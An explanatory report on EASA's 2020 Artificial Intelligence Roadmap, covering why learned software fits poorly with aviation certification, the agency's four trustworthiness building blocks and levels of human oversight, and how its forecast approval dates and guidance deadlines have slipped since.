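# EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0 (February 2020)

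## What is EASA's first AI Roadmap, and why was it written?

*Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first plan for approving machine learning in aviation. Machine learning (ML) means building software by fitting a model to data instead of programming each decision. EASA published the non-binding document, which is about 30 pages long, on 7 February 2020 with the subtitle "A human-centric approach to AI in aviation". In the foreword, Patrick Ky, then the agency's executive director, called it an initial proposal and "a starting point" for discussion with industry, EU member states and other interested parties. EASA said in its launch notice that it would amend the text once a year.

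EASA drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft types, engines and parts. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the law that governs the agency, it prepares measures for the European Commission, which may not change the content of technical rules without first coordinating with EASA. National authorities keep many operational tasks, such as certifying individual aircraft and licensing pilots, as EASA's *What does the Agency do?* explains. EASA's plan for AI therefore matters because the agency will draft any future aviation safety rules on AI and decide whether to certify aircraft types that use it.

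### How aircraft systems gain approval

Certification is the regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. First, the design organisation presents its project, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the "certification basis". Second, it proposes a method of showing that the product meets each requirement, called a "means of compliance", which EASA must accept. Third, it demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. This is the longest step; for a large aircraft, EASA allows five years for the whole project, with extensions if necessary. Finally, if its experts are satisfied with the evidence, EASA issues the certificate.

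Authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as the computer scientist Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The question is always what would happen to that particular aircraft if the software's function failed.

For large aeroplanes the central rule on that question is CS 25.1309, a paragraph of EASA's certification specifications. It deals with "failure conditions", meaning effects on the aircraft or its occupants that arise from one or more failures or errors. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309 attaches approximate numbers:

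| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | About 1 in 1,000 (the applicant need not prove it) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants | About 1 in 10 million |
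| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from historical accident rates. Aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together is one serious accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed ("arbitrarily", according to the guidance) that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

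### Why testing cannot show it

Confirming such a rate by running the system would take too long to be practical. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to run the system without failure for long enough that a system with a rate of exactly λ would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t = ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion failure-free hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same rule, with a multiplier of 4.6 for 99% confidence. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

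Even that assumes ideal conditions. Ladkin points out that the test inputs must have the same statistical distribution as the inputs in future service, and that the testers must detect every failure. He describes a program whose developer was sure it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the general case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If they tested ten copies at once, they would expect to wait about 114,000 years for a single failure, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. They also examined a less demanding approach, repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Using failure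 data from six real programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Very low failure rates are easier to achieve in hardware than in software. According to *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021), a realistic failure rate for hardware is about one in 100,000 hours, and designers reach the much lower target through redundancy. Identical copies of a program, however, contain the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli also considered separately written versions, and found that no practical experiment could establish that these fail independently at such low rates.

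Regulators therefore look at how engineers built the software as well as at how it performs. EASA's guidance accepts that for complex systems exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. In these cases an applicant may use development assurance: planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The software guidelines that Rushby describes, DO-178B, have five levels. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is at Level A and must meet 66 objectives, against 28 at Level D. (DO-178C followed in 2012.)

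The core of the method is traceability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. Tracing in reverse exposes code that no requirement called for.

Rushby acknowledged a gap in this reasoning. The target is a failure rate, but the 66 objectives concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. His case for the method rested largely on experience. As of 2011, he wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He also allowed that the industry's caution, its safety culture and the slow pace of change in aircraft designs might deserve some of the credit. This argument from experience is weaker for a technology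 with no such record.

### Why learned software does not fit

A camera system can learn to find the runway during an approach. Its behaviour then depends on parameters, often millions, that a training process has adjusted automatically to fit example images. Durand and colleagues explain that these numbers do not derive from physics or from requirements, and that different subsets of them affect the result for different inputs. An inspector cannot find the lines that handle a wet runway, as they could in a conventional program. Even if the ordinary code that runs the model is flawless, reading it may reveal almost nothing about what the model will do.

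EASA gave the same diagnosis in the roadmap, writing that the behaviour of an ML application is contained in the data used for training and depends on the learning process. The agency also distinguished determinism from predictability, which people often confuse. An engineer can make a neural network deterministic by freezing it, so that the same image always produces the same answer. The network is still unpredictable, because nobody can be sure in advance what answer a new image will produce. Small changes to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can alter the output.

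EASA wrote that CS 25.1309 "could still be valid" for ML-based systems, provided that additional means of compliance and standards became available. The roadmap is mainly a plan for producing these, which EASA divided into four "building blocks" of trustworthiness. The safety target for a large aeroplane would stay the same. For operations, maintenance, air traffic management and aerodromes, EASA expected to have to adapt the regulations to particular uses, and it wanted one common AI policy for all these fields.

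### Where the roadmap came from

EASA began work on the roadmap in October 2018, when it set up an internal task force on AI. For every field in the agency's remit, the task force had to work out what opportunities and challenges AI would bring to aviation, how it might affect EASA's own organisation, processes and regulations, and what the agency should do about it. By the time the roadmap was published, EASA had already received its first applications for projects that planned a limited use of machine learning.

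The second source was EU policy. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, and in April 2019 the group proposed ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, transparency, accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and data handling, and social and environmental well-being. The guidelines were not legally binding. The Commission invited regulators and others to test them in practice, and EASA agreed to do so for aviation.

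This explains why EASA proposed that applicants answer questions under all seven headings before it would evaluate whether an AI application was acceptable. Aviation engineers are familiar with technical robustness, but fairness and societal well-being are unusual topics in aircraft certification, and CS 25.1309 does not cover them.

Ky's foreword reflects both sources. He compared AI with jet engines in the 1950s and fly-by-wire (electronic flight controls) in the 1980s, thought its impact would probably be unprecedented, and gave four questions that EASA would have to answer:

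- how to establish public trust in AI-based systems;
- how to bring the ethical side of AI, such as transparency and fairness, into safety certification;
- how to prepare the certification of AI systems;
- which standards, protocols and methods would ensure that AI further improves the safety of air transport.

### What it covers

EASA defined AI very broadly, as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". Read literally, this covers much existing automation. It certainly covers expert systems, which apply rules written by people and are still programmed in the traditional way. The roadmap focuses more narrowly on machine learning, including decision trees and neural networks, because established assessment methods fail for these systems. It also covers hybrid systems that combine learned and rule-based parts.

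The uses EASA foresaw were at very different stages of maturity. In the cockpit, AI might advise a busy crew on whether to divert or abandon a landing. In maintenance, it could find early signs of failure in data from a whole fleet. As an example of the industry's interest, EASA cited Airman, an Airbus monitoring service that more than a hundred customers already used, although the agency did not say that Airman relied on ML. In air traffic control, a research institute in Singapore had trained a prototype on recordings of how controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft, and the prototype could propose its own solutions. Drones would need ML to analyse camera or radar images to detect and avoid other aircraft. Autonomous flight, which EASA called the "holy grail", was the furthest off, with industry forecasts reaching to 2035 and later.

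EASA set itself five objectives:

1. Build a "human-centric" framework for judging whether AI is trustworthy.
2. Become one of the leading authorities in the certification of AI.
3. Help Europe's aviation sector to take a lead in AI.
4. Help to shape an efficient programme of AI research in Europe.
5. Take an active part in the EU's wider plans for AI.

The first covers most of the technical work, and EASA called developing the building blocks the roadmap's main objective. The second and third concern standing and competitiveness. EASA had some legal basis for pursuing these, though they may seem strange goals for a safety regulator, because the 2018 regulation also aims to promote research and innovation, including in certification.

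"Human-centric" appears in the roadmap's subtitle and first objective but not in its glossary, so its meaning has to be inferred from how EASA used it. Part of that meaning came from the Commission, which wanted an international consensus on "human-centric AI", and EASA adopted the ethics guidelines that went with that aim. EASA also applied the word to explainability, the ability to give people an understandable account of how an AI application reached its output. It also classified AI applications by the role they leave to a human, from assistance (Level 1) through collaboration (Level 2) to more autonomous machines (Level 3).

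An airliner without pilots could be human-centric in the roadmap's sense, because the term does not require a person to always be in control. At Level 3, the machine performs its functions with no human intervention during operations, and people are involved only in design and oversight. EASA mentioned a further step at which machines would also do much of the design and oversight, under human supervision.

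## What did it say a machine-learning system must show before it can be trusted?

Before approving a machine-learning system, EASA wanted evidence about its ethical effects and the role it leaves to people, the quality of its data and training, the reasons for its outputs, and the protection available when it goes wrong. Each of these is covered by one of four building blocks, which respond to eight problems EASA had found in machine learning. EASA described the blocks only in outline and said all four needed further research.

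### The eight problems

Development assurance concentrates on requirements and code. It does not cover other work that shapes much of an ML system's behaviour, such as preparing data, choosing a type of model and tuning the training settings (problem 1). It is also harder to keep a complete description of what the system should do (problem 2), because the training examples supply part of it, and missing or incorrect examples change the behaviour. EASA expected less trouble with supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer, than with unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, or reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

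A machine-learning system's outputs are hard to predict and explain (problem 3), because the answer to a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data. This is true even of a frozen, deterministic network, though the roadmap's glossary gives determinism and predictability a single definition. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) separated them, defining predictability as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state.

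Developers also cannot guarantee that a model will withstand small changes in its input, or that it has no unintended functions (problem 4). EASA hoped that formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour) might help. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, explains that a neural network often has millions of intermediate values, too many for anyone to check every combination, and that proofs of correctness remain hard to apply to it.

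Aviation also had no standard measures of accuracy or error rate for ML (problem 5), and models are subject to bias and variance (problem 6). According to the roadmap, a model with high bias rests on wrong assumptions and misses real patterns, while one with high variance is so sensitive to its training examples that it learns their random noise.

Problem 7 is that some model designs are more complex than others. EASA thought the convolutional networks used for images would be manageable within proper limits, but recurrent networks, which contain feedback loops, might need their own guidance. Problem 8 is that a system may keep learning in service. A certificate covers a fixed design, but this software would keep changing after EASA had examined it. EASA called such learning incompatible with current certification processes, and in 2023 it still wanted to strongly limit it in safety-related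 systems.

### The gate: trustworthiness analysis

Every applicant would first have to complete the trustworthiness analysis, a set of questions under the seven headings of the EU ethics guidelines. EASA linked some headings to another block; technical robustness, for instance, relates directly to learning assurance. Societal and environmental well-being is not linked to another block, so the analysis itself would need dedicated guidance on it.

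Under the heading of oversight, EASA classified applications by the human's role. It had considered terms such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but found that people could interpret them differently. It used the levels below instead, and later revised them.

| Level | Roadmap 1.0 (2020) | Roadmap 2.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Routine assistance | Human augmentation |
| 1B | Reinforced assistance | Assistance in making decisions and selecting actions |
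| 2A | Human performs a function, machine monitors | Human-AI cooperation |
| 2B | Machine performs a function, human monitors | Human-AI collaboration |
| 3 (3A from 2023) | Machine performs functions with no human intervention in operations | Machine decides and acts, but a human can override it |
| 3B | None | Machine decides and acts, and no human can override it |

The revision changed Level 2 the most. In 2020, Level 2 depended on who performed a function and who watched. By 2023, EASA described it as "human-AI teaming", in which a system can make decisions automatically while a person oversees it. A system that only watches the pilot and gives warnings, which had been Level 2A, no longer clearly belongs at that level.

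Level 3B might cover a drone that has lost its communication link and must act alone. EASA expected that even more autonomous products would need a further subdivision, and perhaps a change to the human oversight article of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with an end user or contributing to decisions.

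A system's level alone does not show how dangerous its failure would be. A Level 1 system that advises a crew to abandon a landing could matter far more to safety than a Level 1 system that helps with paperwork.

### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is the roadmap's replacement for the parts of development assurance that do not work for trained models. EASA wanted enough confidence that the application performs its intended function, which meant opening the "AI black box" as far as practicable. The work would run through the whole life of a model:

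- **Data.** Developers manage data from collection onwards, check that it is correct and complete for the intended function, and look for bias. They keep the test data independent of the training data but consistent with it in distribution.
- **Model.** They justify the type of model and its settings, measure its errors, and include its limitations in the aircraft's safety analysis.
- **Verification.** They check both the training and the finished model on the equipment that will run it, where it must keep the properties it had in development.
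- **Integration.** They examine how the model works with conventional software, other systems and people.
- **Changes.** They work out what evidence they need again after altering the training data, or after retraining all or part of the network.
- **Accidents.** Investigators have to be able to reconstruct what the model did, which may require better data recorders.

These were headings for future guidance. The roadmap does not specify how much data is enough, or what error rate would be acceptable.

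### Explainability and risk mitigation

A model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. EASA gave the example of a network that sorted pictures into wolves and dogs with fairly good accuracy, but used snow in the background as a sign that the animal was a wolf. If the test pictures also show wolves in snow, testers cannot detect the mistake from a high score. EASA suggested that they might find it only by analysing the features that the network's deeper layers retained, which is one form of explainability. EASA left open how to provide explainability outside image recognition, especially for systems that make decisions.

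Risk mitigation starts from the expectation that explanation will sometimes fall short. EASA named five ways of supervising a model that nobody fully understands:

- a person stays in command, or in the loop;
- a monitor checks the output, disables the model if necessary and hands over to a conventional backup;
- fixed rules confine what the model can do;
- a separate AI system watches it;
- in the longer term, the AI might receive a "licence".

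EASA did not explain the licence, though the word suggests an examination of competence like the one a pilot takes.

The trustworthiness analysis always applies, but EASA would adjust the weight of the other three blocks according to the type of application, the criticality of its function and the relevance of the safety mitigations. The roadmap's diagram shows a dial on each of these blocks but gives no scale, so an applicant in 2020 could not work out how much less explainability a system would need if it had a conventional backup.

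### A worked example: ranking notices to pilots

Before a flight, pilots read NOTAMs, short notices about matters such as a closed runway or dangerous airspace. There can be many of them, and missing one may be serious. EASA proposed, as an example of Level 1, an ML tool that ranks NOTAMs to help the pilot pick out the most critical. The tool seems to fit Level 1A, since EASA described preparing flight documents as a routine task. The roadmap doesn't develop the example further, so the steps below only illustrate how the four blocks might apply.

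In the trustworthiness analysis, the developer would have to say who is accountable if a pilot overlooks a notice that the tool put last, and whether the pilot can still see the full list. If the pilot can see it, a failure of the tool should have a limited effect, and the other blocks could require less work.

For learning assurance, the developer might collect old notices and ask experienced pilots to mark the critical ones. Authorities often reissue notices with small changes, so near-copies must not appear in both the training and test data. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because if 2 of the 50 notices for a flight are critical, a tool that marks every notice as unimportant is still right 96% of the time. A better requirement would limit the share of critical notices that the tool ranks low.

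The tool could also have a version of the snow problem. If most critical notices in the training data came from a few busy airports, it might learn to rank notices by airport and rank a runway closure at a small airport too low. An explanation could show the pilot which words raised a notice's rank, and developers could check whether the airport's name had too much influence.

To mitigate the risk, a fixed rule could put any closure of the planned runway at the top, however the model ranked it. If the model failed, the display could return to the usual order. A later version that hid low-ranked notices would need a new assessment, because the pilot could no longer catch the model's mistakes by reading on.

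### From building block to W-shaped process

In March 2020, a month after the roadmap, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing autonomous flight software, published the first attempt to turn learning assurance into a procedure. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) came out of a ten-month project and used a system that guides landings by camera as its example.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Down the left side they turn requirements into a design and then into code; up the right side they test the result against each layer of requirements. CoDANN added steps for data and learning in the middle, which makes a W. In a follow-up report, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, described the steps:

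1. **Requirements management.** Engineers use conventional methods to set out what the system and its ML component must do.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and process data to match the requirements, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the measures of performance, the candidate models, the method of selecting among them, and the software and hardware for training.
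4. **Model training.** They train candidates on the training set and compare them on the validation set until they have a best model.
5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate that one model on the test set and study its failures, which then go into the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's equipment, which usually differs from the computers used for training.
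7. **Inference model verification.** They check that the converted model is fast enough, fits in memory and has kept its accuracy.
8. **Data verification.** They independently confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developers used it correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against the original requirements by conventional methods.

Keeping steps 4 and 5 separate is essential because if developers try many models on the test set and keep the one that scores best, its score may be partly due to luck. A passage in the 2020 report was misleading on this point, and Cima and colleagues corrected it.

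EASA said a guarantee of generalisation was crucial to learning assurance. Generalisation means performing well on data the model has not seen. By the arithmetic used earlier for flight hours, a developer needs about 300,000 test images without an error to be 95% confident that a network errs on fewer than one image in 100,000. Each image must be an independent sample of the conditions in service, so successive frames from a single landing, which look almost alike, do not count separately. The result does not apply to conditions missing from the sample. Cima and colleagues therefore considered it essential that incoming data match the distribution identified during development.

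CoDANN established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible, according to Aviation Today (2021). This evidence is weakened by the fact that one of the two partners was building such systems. EASA noted that the project had relied on certain assumptions and a single use case, and that the next step was to generalise the results. A later draft industry standard, summarised by Cofer (2023), follows the same outline, going from data and training to verification of the trained model, and then to implementation by traditional methods.

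### Are new methods always necessary?

EASA wrote that learning techniques "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches". In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) showed that this is too sweeping. They went through the objectives of the software standard DO-178C for Level D, which applies when a failure would have only minor effects, and concluded that a neural network can meet all of them.

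The argument depends on treating the trained network as a "low-level requirement", the detailed specification from which programmers write code. Engineers write ordinary requirements for what the system should do and train the network before software development begins. At levels above D, developers would have to trace this specification to the requirements above it and show that their tests cover it, which is practically impossible with millions of learned numbers. Level D has no such objectives, so developers need only test the finished software against the ordinary requirements.

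Dmitriev and colleagues limited their claim to supervised networks that do not learn in service, and acknowledged that traceability and test coverage remain unsolved problems above Level D. One common measure of coverage is the share of code that the tests run. A single random input can run all of a network's code, because every input passes through the same simple arithmetic, so a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the network behaves. Their argument succeeds at Level D mainly because the standard does not require the evidence that ML cannot provide. It is a good reason not to delay low-risk uses such as a simple pilot aid, but it does not weaken EASA's case for new methods where failures are more serious.

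The group later tried to go one level higher. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recognises airport signs and could warn the crew, or brake automatically, if the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without permission. It uses two neural networks with different designs. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the networks' outputs and blocks the system's output if they differ too much.

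The group examined 23 additional objectives for Level C. It met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the models. It could justify the other 5, which included traceability and coverage, only by pointing to the double network and the monitor. In the roadmap's terms, risk mitigation made up for the gaps in learning assurance. How well this works depends on whether the networks make different mistakes. The paper measures how much their outputs diverge on simulated images, but doesn't give the rate at which both are wrong at once. The group left fully autonomous taxiing, which would need Level B or A, for future work.

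### How EASA rearranged the blocks

By 2023 EASA had concluded that explainability served two groups, and divided it between two blocks. Developers and auditors need to know how a model produces its results, and investigators need to know how it produced them before an accident. EASA combined this part with learning assurance in a new block called "AI assurance". Pilots and controllers need an explanation they can understand in the time available, so EASA put that part in "human factors for AI", along with human-AI teaming. In the NOTAM example, checking whether an airport's name had undue influence would belong to AI assurance, and highlighting words for the pilot would belong to human factors.

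The other two blocks remained, but the trustworthiness analysis now explicitly included safety and security assessments as well as ethics. The list still had eight problems, but two were new: sharing authority between people and AI, and fitting trained models into aircraft hardware without changing their behaviour. EASA's 2025 draft specifications for Levels 1 and 2 cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

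EASA also came to expect more of human oversight. In 2020 it said that keeping a person in command or in the loop was a way to reduce risk, but didn't explain what that person would need. The 2026 conference paper states that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and called for a workable role with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover.

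The same paper links the amount of evidence needed to how much people rely on a tool. An aviation organisation should have a tool formally qualified if staff use its unverified outputs in safety-related work, but may not need to if someone fully and independently verifies those outputs. By that test, a dispatcher who reads every NOTAM needs less assurance about the ranking tool than one who stops after the first ten.

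EASA has also widened the range of techniques it covers. Roadmap 1.0 concentrated on machine learning, but some applicants later turned to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, because aviation's safety standards were so hard to meet with learned models. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which gives non-binding guidance on AI. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds guidance on symbolic AI and on reinforcement learning, which Roadmap 1.0 had warned might be less predictable. The draft also explores Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

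## When did it expect AI to be approved and rules to be ready, and have the dates held?

Roadmap 1.0 shows two sets of dates on the same chart. Industry forecast the first approvals of AI in 2025, single-pilot commercial air transport (CAT, carrying passengers or cargo for payment) in 2030, and autonomous CAT in 2035. In its own work plan, EASA promised first usable guidance for Level 1 AI in 2021, Level 2 in 2022 and Level 3 in 2024, then final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2026 and Level 3 in 2028. EASA is answerable for the work plan but had less control over the forecast dates, because a company has to develop a system and apply before EASA can approve anything.

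An EASA spokesperson explained in Avionics International's report on the roadmap that 2025 was the applicants' own target date. The report nevertheless began by stating that EASA "expects to certify" the first AI in aircraft systems by 2025. EASA had received the first formal applications in 2019 but would not describe the projects, citing confidentiality.

The two timelines are still connected. The spokesperson said applicants hoping for a certificate in 2025 would need guidance in 2021, while developing their systems. EASA allowed more time at the higher levels. It planned its first Level 2 guidance eight years before single-pilot airliners and its first Level 3 guidance eleven years before autonomous ones.

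A footnote to the chart restricts the 2030 and 2035 forecasts to large aircraft. The 2025 forecast has no such restriction, so approving a pilot aid for a small private aeroplane would meet it.

### The revision of 2023

The first of the promised yearly updates, Roadmap 2.0, came out three years and three months after Roadmap 1.0, and its foreword commits only to amending the document "regularly". EASA wrote that the original scope and plan had remained valid in the meantime. In September 2026 EASA still presented Roadmap 2.0 as its vision and action plan.

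| Milestone | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry forecasts** | | | |
| First approvals | 2025 | 2025 (Level 1) | No public report of a safety-critical approval |
| Single-pilot CAT | 2030 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Autonomous CAT | 2035 | 2050 or later | Not yet due |
| **EASA's work** | | | |
| First Level 1 guidance | 2021 | Already published | December 2021 |
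| First Level 2 guidance | 2022 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023, final paper in March 2024 |
| First Level 3 guidance | 2024 | 2025 (draft) | Draft in June 2026 |
| Final Level 1 and 2 guidance | 2026 | 2026 | Still in draft in September 2026 |
| Final Level 3 guidance | 2028 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Updated roadmap | Every year | "Regularly" | One update, in May 2023 |

In 2020, EASA expected autonomous airliners in 15 years. In 2023, it expected them in at least 27 years, which moved the date back by at least 15 years. EASA said the 2035 date for single-pilot flight was "not a formal target" but a prediction based on what the major companies expected.

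EASA said the original dates came from a forecast by the major companies in large commercial aircraft, and that it had expected to adjust them. It said the forecast had helped by prompting an "aggressive" timetable for its own work, which produced early guidance for the first applicants. This defence is fair for Level 1, where applicants were already waiting, but weaker for Level 3, because EASA missed its deadline for that guidance and the forecast date for the airliners that would have needed it slipped by at least 15 years.

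EASA kept its forecast of 2025 for the first Level 1 approvals and thought they might come earlier, given the progress of current applications.

### EASA's own deadlines

EASA met its first deadline. It opened public consultation on the Level 1 guidance in April 2021, as Cima and colleagues note, and published the resulting 174-page concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, that December.

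The Level 2 guidance was two months late if the draft counts, and 14 months late if only the final paper does. EASA released the draft in February 2023, after the target year had ended, and Roadmap 2.0 treated it as part of what the early timetable had achieved. The final paper followed on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

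The concept paper for Level 3 AI took even longer. EASA published the draft on 3 June 2026, although the original target was 2024 and the revised target was 2025. Comments were due by 12 August. EASA described it as the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0.

The delay to Level 3 guidance probably matters little to airlines, which do not expect to need it for many years. Drone companies have more reason to complain because, as EASA observed in both roadmaps, they wanted to reach full autonomy sooner than the rest of the industry.

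### PilotEye and the first approval

PilotEye, a product whose progress is unusually public, offers one way to check the forecast of a first approval in 2025. It uses a camera and neural networks to detect other aircraft, birds, gliders and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. Unlike many existing warning systems, it can detect aircraft that do not transmit their position. Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on CoDANN, supplies the technology, and its partner is the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne.

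Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the product at the same time, according to the developers' own account in Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. EASA published its Level 1 guidance that same month. The application was for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing type of aircraft.

The target date then moved repeatedly:

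- In May 2023 Avidyne was aiming for certification that year, as Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, reported.
- Later, Daedalean expected it by the end of 2024 or early in 2025, according to Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*.
- In June 2025 the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, an article based on the company's account.

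The last of these dates already looked optimistic. Authorities usually audit airborne software in four stages, which cover the plans, the development work, the verification and the finished product. PilotEye had passed two stages in the three and a half years since the application, which left about six months for the other two. The third began in the summer of 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. This stage normally examines test evidence, where learned software is hardest to fit into existing methods.

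The developers had chosen a fairly manageable case, because PilotEye supplements other traffic warnings and the pilot's own eyes, and its networks do not learn in service. The developers sought approval at Level C, the software level for failures with major effects, which is one level above where Dmitriev and colleagues found the existing objectives sufficient. AOPA's article goes too far in calling the system "always predictable", because its networks are deterministic but not necessarily predictable.

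There appears to be no public report that either authority has certified PilotEye. In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) included it among the AI products coming to private aviation but did not describe it as certified. The lack of a report doesn't prove that PilotEye is uncertified, but its developers had good reason to announce what they expected to be the world's first approval of its kind.

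Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for about $225 million, Aerospace Testing International reported. Destinus said the civil work would continue, but it also wanted the technology for military navigation and missiles. It put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of its military programmes.

### Other candidates

According to Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the first approval might go not to PilotEye but to a system that warns crews when they risk running off the end of a runway, with traffic detection to follow. But in October 2025, when the forecast had less than three months left to come true, AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. No approval seems to have been reported since.

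Large aircraft are further behind. Airbus is developing a vision system that could guide automatic landings at airports without advanced ground equipment. In August 2026 the system was still a research project and "far from commercial certification", according to Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026).

New tools for air traffic controllers follow a different approval route because they do not need an aircraft certificate. Roadmap 1.0 described a system at Heathrow that adjusts the spacing of landing aircraft in strong headwinds. Heathrow already used the basic system, and developers were adding machine learning to refine the spacing.

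The FAA, which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States, has gone further. According to Daleo (2026), in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, it planned to introduce SMART, an AI platform that predicts and manages traffic flows, in airspace above 24,000 feet, possibly in September 2026. By November it had used SMART to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). This shows that AI is entering air traffic management, but an authority's use of its own tool is not the kind of approval the roadmap forecast.

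### Single-pilot airliners

The companies behind the 2020 forecast planned to remove people from the cockpit in stages. AI would first assist a normal crew. A "virtual co-pilot" would then allow one pilot to fly alone, and later the aircraft would fly itself, at first under human supervision.

By 2023 EASA was distinguishing between two versions of the middle stage. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that two pilots can cover a longer flight. In single-pilot operations, the whole flight has only one pilot. Roadmap 2.0 links both to Level 2 AI and forecasts them for around 2035.

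EASA also commissioned a safety study of both ideas, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing. Toilet breaks are also a problem, and nobody cross-checks the lone pilot's actions. A colleague woken in an emergency needs time to become fully alert.

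Airbus and Dassault had both explored long-range aircraft that one pilot could fly during the cruise. Pilots' associations, including the European Cockpit Association, oppose the idea and regard the second pilot as a safeguard against these problems. The dispute is largely about whether a machine could take over that role. The study's main finding concerns current cockpits, so it doesn't rule out a future design that monitors the pilot's condition and checks each action. But the AI in such a design would be far more critical than a traffic warning, because it would have to replace a trained person when the other pilot fails. PilotEye is apparently still uncertified, so a date of 2035 leaves little time to gain experience with simpler systems first.

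### From open rules to draft specifications

In 2020 EASA did not see the law as an obstacle to machine learning. It described the rules as an "open framework" because many of them set an objective and leave the method to the applicant. Aircraft design still lacked accepted means of compliance, and EASA planned to fill such gaps through its common AI policy instead of separate guidance for each field.

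The first applications required project-specific documents, in which an authority records how it will treat an unusual question. According to Daedalean, in April 2022 the FAA issued an "issue paper" on neural networks and EASA issued a "certification review item". EASA uses certification review items partly to set special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing specifications do not adequately cover. By May 2023 EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

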